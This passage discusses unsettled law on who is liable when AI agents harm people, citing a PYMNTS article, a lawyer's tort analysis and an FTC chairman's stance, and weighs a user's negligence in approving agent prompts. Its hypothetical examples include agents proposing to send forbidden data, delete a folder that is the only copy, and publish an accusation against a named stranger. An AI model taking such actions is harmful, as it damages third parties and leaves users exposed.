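The law on this is still unsettled. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* described who is liable when an agent harms consumers as "wide open". In the United States, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, discusses whether negligence is an adequate basis for judging harm by agents, which he considers relevant to both AI companies and users. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat agents as independent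 actors. That position would stop a company from blaming its agent, but would not settle how to divide responsibility between the company and the user.

Much will depend on what the user could have learned from the prompt. A user who let an agent send report.csv to an auditor has a good defence against a charge of carelessness if nothing in the prompt suggested that the file contained forbidden data. The defence is much weaker for someone who approved the deletion of a folder clearly labelled as the only copy. A user whose agent asks to publish an accusation against a named stranger has good reason to read the accusation before approving it, even if the request is the fiftieth prompt of the day.
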